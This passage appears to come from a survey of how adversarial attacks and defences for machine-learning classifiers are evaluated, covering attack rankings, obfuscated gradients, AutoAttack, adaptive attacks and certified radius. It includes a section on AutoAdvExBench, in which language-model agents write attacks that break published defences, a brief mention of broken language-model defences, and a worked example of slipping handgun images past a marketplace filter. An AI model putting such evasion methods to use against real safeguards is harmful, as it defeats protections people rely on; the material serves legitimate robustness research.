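With θ = 0, only the norm counts. With θ = 2, time counts twice as much as the norm.

Like Cinà and colleagues, they scored each attack by the area between its curve and the best curve from all the attacks combined. No single attack was best at every budget. They measured how similar the rankings were under different conditions using a rank correlation, which equals 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

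| What changed | What happened to the ranking |
|---|---|
| Norm | Changed greatly, most of all between L0 and L∞ |
| Weight on computing time (MNIST) | Changed greatly under L0, gradually under L2 and hardly at all under L∞ |
| Data set | CIFAR-10's ranking resembled no other; the rankings for MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures were almost the same under L∞ |
| Adversarial training | Changed most under L2, especially on malware, MNIST and clothing pictures |

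Adversarial training produced the most striking reversal. On MNIST under L2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Ten attacks picked at random would have a median rank of about 288, so the best attacks on the ordinary model did worse than a random selection would be expected to do.

That figure probably exaggerates how much sensible attacks differ. Many of the 576 combinations are ones nobody would choose. With an L0 attack, for example, a random start uses up most of the budget before the search begins. Attacks that share most of their parts may also move up and down the ranking together, so the top ten aren't ten independent cases. Sheatsley and colleagues compared the four best-known L∞ attacks on MNIST and found nearly identical curves.

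Their MNIST results also include real attacks that rank very differently under different measures. Under L2, DeepFool and a related attack called FAB cut the model's accuracy sharply with almost no perturbation, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed more. But Carlini and Wagner's attack brought accuracy below 1%, which DeepFool and FAB never did, so it would rank ahead of them if attacks were compared by the budget needed to get below 1%.

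Studies even differ on general design advice, such as which optimiser an attack should use. Sheatsley and colleagues found that Adam won half of its 503 statistically significant comparisons, more than any rival, but Cinà and colleagues found that the best attacks in their benchmark used it only occasionally. The two studies used different models, data and attacks, so both findings could be right.

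### Transfer attacks and the baseline from 2018

For transfer attacks, researchers also choose the substitute model and the target models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255, ten steps and usually a ResNet-50 as the substitute. They measured success on 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

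MI-FGSM, an attack from 2018, is a useful baseline. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. The table lists some attacks of the same kind, which change how the attacker computes or uses gradients. Four of the later ones did not beat MI-FGSM's average, and neither did several attacks of other kinds. The last column excludes the substitute, which is one of the 13 models, because nearly every attack succeeds on it.

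| Attack | Average over 13 models | Average over the 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (no momentum) | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGS²M | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| PC-I-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The table doesn't prove that the four later papers were wrong. I-FGS²M, as Wang and colleagues describe it, changes how I-FGSM sizes its steps and has no momentum. It beats I-FGSM, and might beat MI-FGSM if momentum were added. AI-FGTM's result is harder to explain this way because it already includes a form of momentum. The table also shows real progress in the field, since MEF, one of the newest attacks in it, succeeds on more than twice as many unseen cases as MI-FGSM.

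Several later attacks don't beat VMI-FGSM, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of unfair comparisons. But VMI-FGSM computes many gradients at each step, while a simpler attack computes one, so it may do better because of the extra computation.

The choice of target models can also reverse a ranking. The attacks DeCoWA and L2T both distort the image in various ways before computing the gradient. DeCoWA had the higher success rate on each of the three unseen convolutional networks, averaging 97% against 93%. L2T had the higher rate on each of the four vision transformers, averaging about 80% against 70%. If a paper tested only one kind of network, that choice would determine which attack appeared clearly better.

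Wang and colleagues also warn about details that papers often leave out. Some studies test altered images as exact decimal numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save the image to a file, which rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Updated versions of popular ResNet models are harder to fool than older versions with the same name, so an attack tested on an old version may look better than a newer attack tested on an updated one.

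### When a better baseline removes the advantage

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) examined whether an improvement still helps when researchers add it to a strong attack instead of a weak one. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Many of these methods are additions to a basic attack, and their inventors often tested them on a simple one such as I-FGSM. Li and colleagues searched for a better starting point and found one that combines momentum, random noise, resizing, shifting and dropping patches of the perturbation.

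The table gives the target models' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Addition | Substitute model | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average of ten | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | Average of ten | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| None | ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA | ResNet-50 | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| MoreBayesian | ResNet-50 | 63.40% | 27.09% |

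NAA alters the loss so that the attack disrupts features inside the network. Adding it to I-FGSM lowered accuracy by 19 points, more than any other method of its kind, but adding it to the stronger attack made no difference. RFA and MoreBayesian change the substitute model instead. RFA was better than MoreBayesian when added to I-FGSM, but MoreBayesian was better with the stronger attack, where RFA did worse than no addition at all.

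The clearest evidence of unequal comparison comes from Li and colleagues' test of three methods, VT, IR and TAIG. At each step, these methods average gradients computed on many randomly altered copies of the image, but their inventors credited other ideas for their success. Li and colleagues built a baseline for each method with the same random alterations and the same number of gradient computations, but without the credited idea. Each baseline did better than the method it matched. VT is the "V" in VMI-FGSM, the attack that Wang and colleagues use as a yardstick, so at least part of that attack's lead seems to come from averaging more gradients.

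Li and colleagues also invented MoreBayesian, which ranked first in its category in their benchmark. Independent tests by Wang and colleagues give this result some support. Among the eight attacks they tested that combine several models, MoreBayesian had the highest average success rate, at 74.1%, compared with 67.1% for the next best.

The perturbation budget may explain some of NAA's disappointing result. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that methods that target meaningful features, including NAA, generally need larger perturbations to do well. TA-Bench's budget is half the 16/255 that Wang and colleagues used. It would be reasonable to test such methods at 16/255, though also reasonable to object that people can see changes of that size.

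### Unequal information in query-based attacks

When attackers can query the target model, a comparison is fair only if each attack gets the same information. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can send queries, how much information the model returns, and the amount and quality of relevant data the attacker starts with. A model may return only its top label, the scores of its few most likely classes, or the scores of every class.

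Some papers gave their new attack more information than the baselines. For example, a hybrid attack might use both queries and a substitute model, while the baseline uses only queries. When Suya and colleagues gave one such baseline substitute models too, the original paper's claim to outperform it no longer held. The original comparison had measured the benefit of having a substitute model.

The amount of research on a setting also affects which attacks look strong. An attacker who sees the scores of the top few classes knows more than one who sees only the top label, so the first should do at least as well. Suya and colleagues built an attack that beat all earlier ones that use the top few scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label, because researchers had put much more work into label-only attacks. Beating every earlier attack in a little-studied setting is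 therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong.

Different measures also favour different families of attack. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks on deep networks that estimate gradients from queries tend to find smaller perturbations, while attacks based on random search tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially under L∞. Reporting median distance will therefore tend to favour gradient estimation, while reporting success at 8/255 will tend to favour random search.

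For transfer attacks, where the work happens on the attacker's own computer, Suya and colleagues recommend comparing by running time. Papers usually allow each attack the same number of iterations, but an attack that takes a fifth of a second per iteration can run 50 in the time a one-second attack runs ten. In their experiments, some attacks had higher success rates when equal time let them run more iterations. The drawback is that running time depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written.

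The choice of images also affects how many queries an attack needs. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, in 14,950 evaluations, and found that every query-based attack needed more queries on images far from the decision boundary. A test set with many borderline images would therefore make any such attack appear to need few queries. If two papers choose their images differently, their query counts can't be compared.

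### Graphs and the choice of targets

The same problems appear outside image classification. A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, partly from the nodes it links to. The attacker adds or removes a few links to make the model mislabel a chosen node, and the number of changes takes the place of ε. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven attacks on six data sets in about 453,000 training runs.

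Most earlier papers copied their method of choosing target nodes from the paper on Nettack, one of the first attacks of this kind. That paper used 40 nodes: the ten that the model classified most confidently, the ten it classified correctly but least confidently, and 20 chosen at random. This method rarely picks nodes with many links, because a typical graph has few of them. Those nodes are also the hardest to attack, since changing one link matters less when a node has a hundred than when it has three. Ngo and colleagues added ten nodes with the most links and ten with the fewest. On the best-connected nodes, the attacks succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even against models with no defence.

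The order of the attacks depended on whether linked nodes in the graph usually belonged to the same class, as when papers cite others in their own field. The table gives average ranks among the seven attacks on undefended models, where 1 is best.

| Attack | Linked nodes mostly alike | Linked nodes mostly different |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND (simple baseline) | 6.27 | 2.33 |

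L¹D-RND picks links to change using only each node's features and number of links, without gradients or a substitute model. It came close to the top on the second kind of graph. On the first kind, it was the best attack in 19 of 45 tests against defended models attacked after training. Any new graph attack should at least beat this baseline, but many published attacks were not compared with one like it.

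Some of these results vary widely from run to run. On one graph, the baseline's success rate with a single changed link was 24.9% with a standard deviation of 33.1 points, so a ranking from one run on that graph would mean very little.

Tuning the model under attack also affected the success rate. Ngo and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on separate validation data, as a company would, whereas many earlier studies used fixed settings. For one combination of attack and model, tuning shifted the rate by about 15 points on average. Tuned models were usually easier to attack on two data sets but sometimes harder on a third.

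On the largest graph, with about 169,000 nodes, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. Of those three, SGA had the highest success rate at every budget. Nettack, which led on small graphs, did not finish, so the time limit determined which attacks could be ranked. Ngo and colleagues helped invent GOttack, one of the seven attacks, but it did not rank first overall in their tests.

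### Selection, tuning and publication habits

There are at least three ways for authors to end up reporting that their own attack is best. They may try many settings and report the ones where it wins. They may tune their own attack carefully and run competing attacks with default settings. Or everyone may act in good faith, but journals and conferences mostly accept papers that report a win.

An author could easily choose a setting that favours their own attack. If two attacks are equally good and each setting favours one or the other at random, an author who tries five settings has a 97% chance of finding at least one where their own attack wins. Real settings resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but an author could also try more than five. None of these benchmarks provides direct evidence that anyone did this. A published result looks the same whether its author chose 8/255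 before the experiment or after seeing the results, so investigators would need records of the experiments that authors ran but did not report.

There is good evidence that unequal tuning and unequal conditions can change how attacks rank. Li and colleagues' matched baselines beat three published methods, and Suya and colleagues overturned a published claim by giving the baseline the same kind of help. Results also differ between libraries, so an honest author could get a poor result for a rival method by downloading the wrong version.

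Researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own attack than a rival's, which can give it a large advantage even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose an attack's success rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of three points. The best of 20 settings will be about 5.6 points above the average. An author who tries 20 settings for their own attack and one for a rival's can therefore expect a lead of more than five points, even if the two attacks are equally good.

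The evidence on publication habits is indirect, because none of these studies counted unpublished attacks that failed to outperform earlier ones. Cinà and colleagues observe that each new attack appears to outperform its predecessors. This could happen because papers without such a result rarely appear, or because attacks keep improving, as some did between MI-FGSM's 38.3% and MEF's 77.5%. Experimental design provides better evidence of habit. Researchers kept using Nettack's target nodes for years, although those nodes hid how badly attacks did on well-connected ones.

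These explanations call for different remedies. Publishing every run would show when favorable results had been selected, and tuning all attacks equally would remove the advantage of those tuned more carefully. Neither would get unsuccessful attacks published, because that requires journals and conferences willing to accept them.

### What would settle a ranking claim

A claim that attack A is better than attack B should specify the attacker, for example one with full access and 1,000 steps under L∞, or one with a single ResNet-50 and an hour of computing time. Both attacks should then be tested with the same information, images, models and limit on computation.

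Both attacks also need equal tuning. The simplest rule is to try the same number of settings for each attack on separate validation images, as Li and colleagues did with 500 images. Each attack should run in its best available version, preferably one that its inventors have checked. If a result depends on a particular library's defaults, the paper should claim only that the library's version of the attack is better.

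A paper comparing attacks A and B should report both curves in full, with the smallest successful distance for each image, so that others can recompute the result at any budget. Comparing the attacks image by image also gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. If A and B give different results on 10% of images, about 960 images are enough to estimate the gap in success rates to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. That covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Random starting points, retrained models and different architectures each add uncertainty, so the experiment needs several of each.

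Authors could settle most of these choices by publishing their plan before running the tests. A separate team with no attack in the comparison could run the tests. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and a simple random baseline are easy to include and would show whether the top-ranked attack beats more than a weak alternative.

If A's curve stays below B's at every budget and on every kind of model tested, A is the better attack for that attacker. If the curves cross, the accurate result to report is the crossing point. For the two attacks at the start of this section, A succeeds more often below 6/255 and B succeeds more often above it. Someone testing a model could also run both attacks and count a success on an image if either one fools the model. Cinà and colleagues found that no attack in their benchmark matched the combined result of all of them, so even a low-ranked attack can be worth running if it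 succeeds on images where the others fail.

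## Whether a defence's score survives a stronger attack

Researchers who propose a defence want attacks to fail, so a bug or badly chosen setting that weakens an attack makes their results look better, whereas it would hurt the results of researchers proposing the attack. A measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so the robust accuracy in a defence paper is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and readers can't tell from the number alone how close it is to the true value.

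A weak attack can make the worse of two defences appear better. Suppose one model's robust accuracy would be 30% under the best possible attack, but its developers use a weak attack and report 50%. Another team tests its own model thoroughly and reports 41%, close to the true figure of 40%. The first model then appears to lead by nine points.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks on new defences very often fail because the person applying them made a correctable mistake. They want testers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep a small secret, but it should be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker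 to work out from queries.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most full-access attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker may find them by searching another way. Athalye and colleagues call these useless gradients "obfuscated gradients" and describe three causes. The model may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may behave randomly, so that a gradient computed once is wrong the next time. Or it may run so many computations in sequence that the gradient becomes tiny or enormous.

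"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each defence's inventors had argued, but not proved, that it resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

To attack steps without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues used a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. For example, suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels and passes the result, g(x), to a classifier f. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But g(x) is close to x. The attacker can therefore run the whole model to get its prediction, then compute the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing:

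gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the attack usually succeeds after enough steps. Against defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. They changed variables to avoid differentiating through the long chains of computation in other defences.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Some of these figures were measured without the adversarial training that the inventors had combined with their defence. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not refute its inventors' claims.

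Obfuscated gradients have testable symptoms. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If 100,000 random points in the norm ball include an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack isn't working properly.

### How AutoAttack removes the settings

A researcher who knows these symptoms can still choose a bad step size. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that testers would not have to make such choices.

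Its main component is the self-adjusting attack APGD, which starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the norm ball under L∞. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous check, unless it halved the step size at that previous check.

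The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also fail. Suppose a model gives its top three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all the model's predictions the same, but its confidence in the top class becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

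loss = −(score of the true class − best score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the new loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against APGD with a targeted form of the new loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks: APGD with each of the two losses, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which is a random search that uses no gradients. It counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. The variety matters because FAB, Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy each did more than 50 points worse than the best attack on at least one model.

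Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an evaluation using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, which put it 17th. Madry and colleagues' older model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% and overtook it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

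### Gains that came from training settings

A defence's score can hold up under AutoAttack and still mislead readers about why the model is robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that much of the apparent progress in adversarial training came from researchers' choice of when to stop training.

Extra training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but it can reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues repeated Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy reached 56.8% partway through, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The 2019 paper introducing TRADES, a method that many saw as a substantial advance, had reported 56.6% against an attack of the same size, but for a model whose training was stopped early. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES model to the end, its robust accuracy dropped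 to 49.4%.

Rice and colleagues chose the best stopping point by looking at test results, which could exaggerate a model's accuracy. To check this, they held back 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, robust accuracy was 53.1% when they chose the stopping point with the held-back images and 53.3% when they chose it with the test set, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results also support the comparison with TRADES. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model had a robust accuracy of 53.42%, and the TRADES model had 53.08%.

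Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings used in 21 adversarial training methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. One setting is weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Four of the methods used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with each value and changed nothing else.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
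|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing only the weight decay changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points, as much as many new defences are supposed to add. It barely affected clean accuracy, so a researcher who checked only clean accuracy wouldn't notice a badly chosen value.

An older method can also look worse than it is because of its training settings. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased one TRADES model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.85% to 54.64%. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES models without changing the method, and these models beat the best earlier AutoAttack results for models trained without extra data.

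Weak attacks can understate how much a training technique reduces robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops the attack early while generating training images. One version raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and lowered robust accuracy against a 10-step attack by only 0.4 points, but robust accuracy fell by 2.5 points under the stronger AutoAttack.

These experiments used CIFAR-10 and a few kinds of network, and the best settings may differ on other datasets or networks. But a paper that credits a three-point gain to a new defence needs a baseline trained with equally well-chosen settings.

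### Attacks built for one defence

By 2020 most defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether those attacks were good enough. They picked 13 defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all of them. Twelve of the 13 teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results.

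The table shows six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
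| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Existing kinds of attack were enough to break some of these defences. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used gradient attacks of only ten steps. Making the steps three times larger reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image brought accuracy down to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times brought it to zero.

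The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to defeat gradient-based attacks. As the input changes, different values become the largest in a layer, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another. The gradient at a point describes only the stretch containing that point. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations around the image, then followed that slope for 100 steps.

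The original work on asymmetrical adversarial training seemed sound, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. The defence has a detector for each class and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector flags it. The original adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for every wrong class, although an attacker needs to fool only one, so it used part of its perturbation budget on changes that didn't help. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result.

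Combining a defence with adversarial training can make a model weaker than adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained ME-Net kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with only adversarial training kept over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's training was probably too weak to find the worst images.

The defences were chosen to show a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. It does show that withstanding the adaptive attack in its own paper is weak evidence of a defence's robustness, unless the authors tried hard to make the attack work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same problem in language models. It re-tested published defences, and most were much easier to break than their original evaluations had suggested.

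### Asking language-model agents to break defences

Designing an attack for each defence takes skilled people a lot of time. The team that studied the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work.

An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the usual L∞ budget. It can write and run any program. A computer can score the results without a judge by checking the size of each change and whether the model's label is wrong. The agent counts as breaking the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

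The team found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Those 46 gave 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as clear exercises for a course.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the real code, broke 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only 6 or 9 of the real implementations (the paper gives both figures). General-purpose coding agents that did not use the team's step-by-step procedure broke none.

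The procedure shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

| Stage | Real implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

On twenty implementations, the agent failed before it had a working model to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, often because the agents called functions that version didn't have. The failures therefore reflect the agents' ability to handle messy code more than the strength of the defences.

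These results are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures don't measure what agents can do now. Even then, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

### Is a standard suite enough?

One argument for a standard suite such as AutoAttack is that it tests every defence the same way. With adaptive attacks, an expert may spend a month on one defence and an afternoon on another, and then the two scores aren't comparable. A suite is also practical to run on every new model, and AutoAttack would have corrected nearly all the overestimates in Croce and Hein's study without anyone studying the individual defences.

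Tramèr and colleagues reply that, as an informal rule, someone can build a weak defence that stops any given attack. A suite of attacks that everyone knows in advance is therefore easy to defeat, even by accident. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many of the defences they studied, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks in a suite, but it builds its suites from the attacks in AutoAttack. A defence that stops all of those attacks would probably stop the new suites too.

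AutoAttack was tested on four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while their attacks succeeded completely. For example, it left a k-winners-take-all model with 18.5% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under the attack built for that defence. AutoAttack was stronger against the adversarially trained ME-Net, leaving it with 26.3% accuracy, compared with 32% under the tailored attack. The two teams may have tested different versions of these models, but the ME-Net result suggests that a tailored attack isn't always stronger.

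How much an attack suite misses seems to depend on the defence. If a defence changes only how researchers train an ordinary network, AutoAttack usually gives a good estimate of its robustness. On RobustBench, a stronger attack lowered the MeanSparse model's score by about two points, though that was enough to change which model ranked first. If a defence adds randomness, steps with no useful derivative or a detector, its score means little until someone has tested the defence with an attack designed for it.

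The strongest objection to a fixed suite of attacks is that the attacks don't change in response to the results. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence comprehensively, because a person had to adapt the attack. An AI agent that reads the code, tries an attack and revises it is both automatic and adaptive. If agents become good enough at this, they could tailor an attack to every defence at low cost, with the same computing time for each.

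### How to find out

An experiment could measure how much a standard attack suite misses. Researchers would collect perhaps 60 recent defences with working code, half that change only the training and half that add other parts. They would run AutoAttack on the defences it can handle and publish the scores. Expert teams and agents would then have a fixed number of hours to lower each score, using the same norm and perturbation budget. Researchers would also include a few models with deliberately hidden weaknesses to check whether the testers could find them.

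If the tailored attacks lowered the scores of the 30 training-only defences by no more than a point or two, a suite would be enough for most comparisons between such defences. Up to about 10% of such defences could still have larger hidden weaknesses, because a sample of 30 can't rule that out with 95% confidence. The researchers should also retrain each defence and its baseline with equally well-tuned settings, to check that any advantage comes from the new idea.

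Only a proof can guarantee that a particular model's score will survive stronger attacks. For the RobustBench entry whose proven accuracy is within 0.4 points of its accuracy under attack, no future attack can lower the score by more than that. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend proofs where possible, but note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them. These networks were usually much less robust than the best unproven defences appeared to be. A proof also covers only the images that researchers checked, not new images that users upload.

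## What a fuller set of measurements would have to capture

A success rate and a perturbation norm can both be correct and still mislead a reader. For instance, they don't show how many attempts the attacker made or whether the altered picture still shows the same thing. The table lists eight quantities that a fuller report would include.

| Quantity | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Success across budgets | Calling one method better when the order reverses at a slightly larger ε |
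| Attacker effort | Treating an attack that takes weeks of expert work like one that anyone can download |
| Number of attempts | Comparing a single try with hundreds |
| Validity of the altered input | Counting a picture that now shows something else, or malware that no longer runs |
| Reliability of the success test | Counting a judge's errors as successes |
| Uncertainty across runs | Mistaking luck for a better method |
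| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Praising a model that resists attacks but fails its ordinary users |
| Severity of the failure | Giving a harmless slip the same weight as a dangerous one |

Scionis and colleagues want the first of these, the full curve of accuracy against budget, to be the main tool for evaluating robustness. The curve doesn't supply the measurements in the other seven rows.

### A worked report

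Suppose an online marketplace bans handgun sales and uses an image classifier to block pictures of handguns. Researchers test an attack that alters a seller's picture to get it past the filter. They start with 1,000 handgun pictures, and the filter blocks 940 of them before any alteration. The researchers attack those 940 on their own copy of the filter. Each attempt is a complete search from a new random start.

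| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Success across budgets (ten attempts) | 41% at 4/255, 70% at 8/255, 95% at 16/255 |
| Number of attempts (at 8/255) | 38% with one, 70% with ten |
| Attacker effort | Three weeks of expert work to build; then 900 queries and four minutes of computing per picture |
| Validity | People still see a handgun in 592 of the 658 successes at 8/255 |
| Reliability of the success test | 526 of the 658 also get past the marketplace's own filter when uploaded as ordinary files |
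| Uncertainty across runs | Confirmed success from 44% to 57% in five runs, with the filter retrained each time |
| Ordinary inputs | The filter blocks 94% of unaltered handgun pictures and 3% of permitted pictures |
| Severity | 38 test listings stay up for more than a day before a moderator removes them |

A paper that gave only one number would probably report a success rate of 70%, or 658 of 940 pictures. But 10% of those 658 no longer show a handgun, and 20% fail when uploaded to the real site. Given only those percentages, the number that pass both checks could be anywhere from 460 to 526, so the researchers have to apply both checks to the same pictures. If 474 pass both, the confirmed success rate is 474 of 940, or 50%.

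The choice of pictures makes the rate uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Retraining the filter changes the rate by more than that, so a rival attack that scored 54% in a single run would not be clearly better.

The row on ordinary inputs matters most to the marketplace. Suppose a stricter setting would cut confirmed success from 50% to 20% but raise wrongful blocks from 3% to 11%. With 100,000 permitted pictures a day, the marketplace would wrongly block 8,000 more of them daily to stop 60% of the attacks that now succeed.

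### Average certified radius

Eight quantities are harder to rank than one, so researchers have also looked for a better single score. Certified radius is the most rigorous candidate because it comes with a proof. The most popular way to obtain one for large networks is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the model gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives its most common label with probability p, no L2 change smaller than

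R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed model's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute p exactly, so researchers classify N noisy copies and use a cautious estimate, which usually makes the guarantee hold with 99.9% confidence.

To compare methods, many papers average this radius over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that easy images dominate the average. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius. Gaining as much on a hard image would require raising p from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below 0.5 adds nothing, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the average unchanged.

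The simplest example compares two classifiers on a data set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images, with p = 1. The other is right on every image, with p = 0.9. The table gives each classifier's average certified radius for σ = 1.

| Noisy copies per image | Always gives the same answer | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
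| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice as the number of copies increases, although neither classifier has changed. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier always scores higher. At the usual 100,000, it scores about 1.9, while the other can't exceed 1.28.

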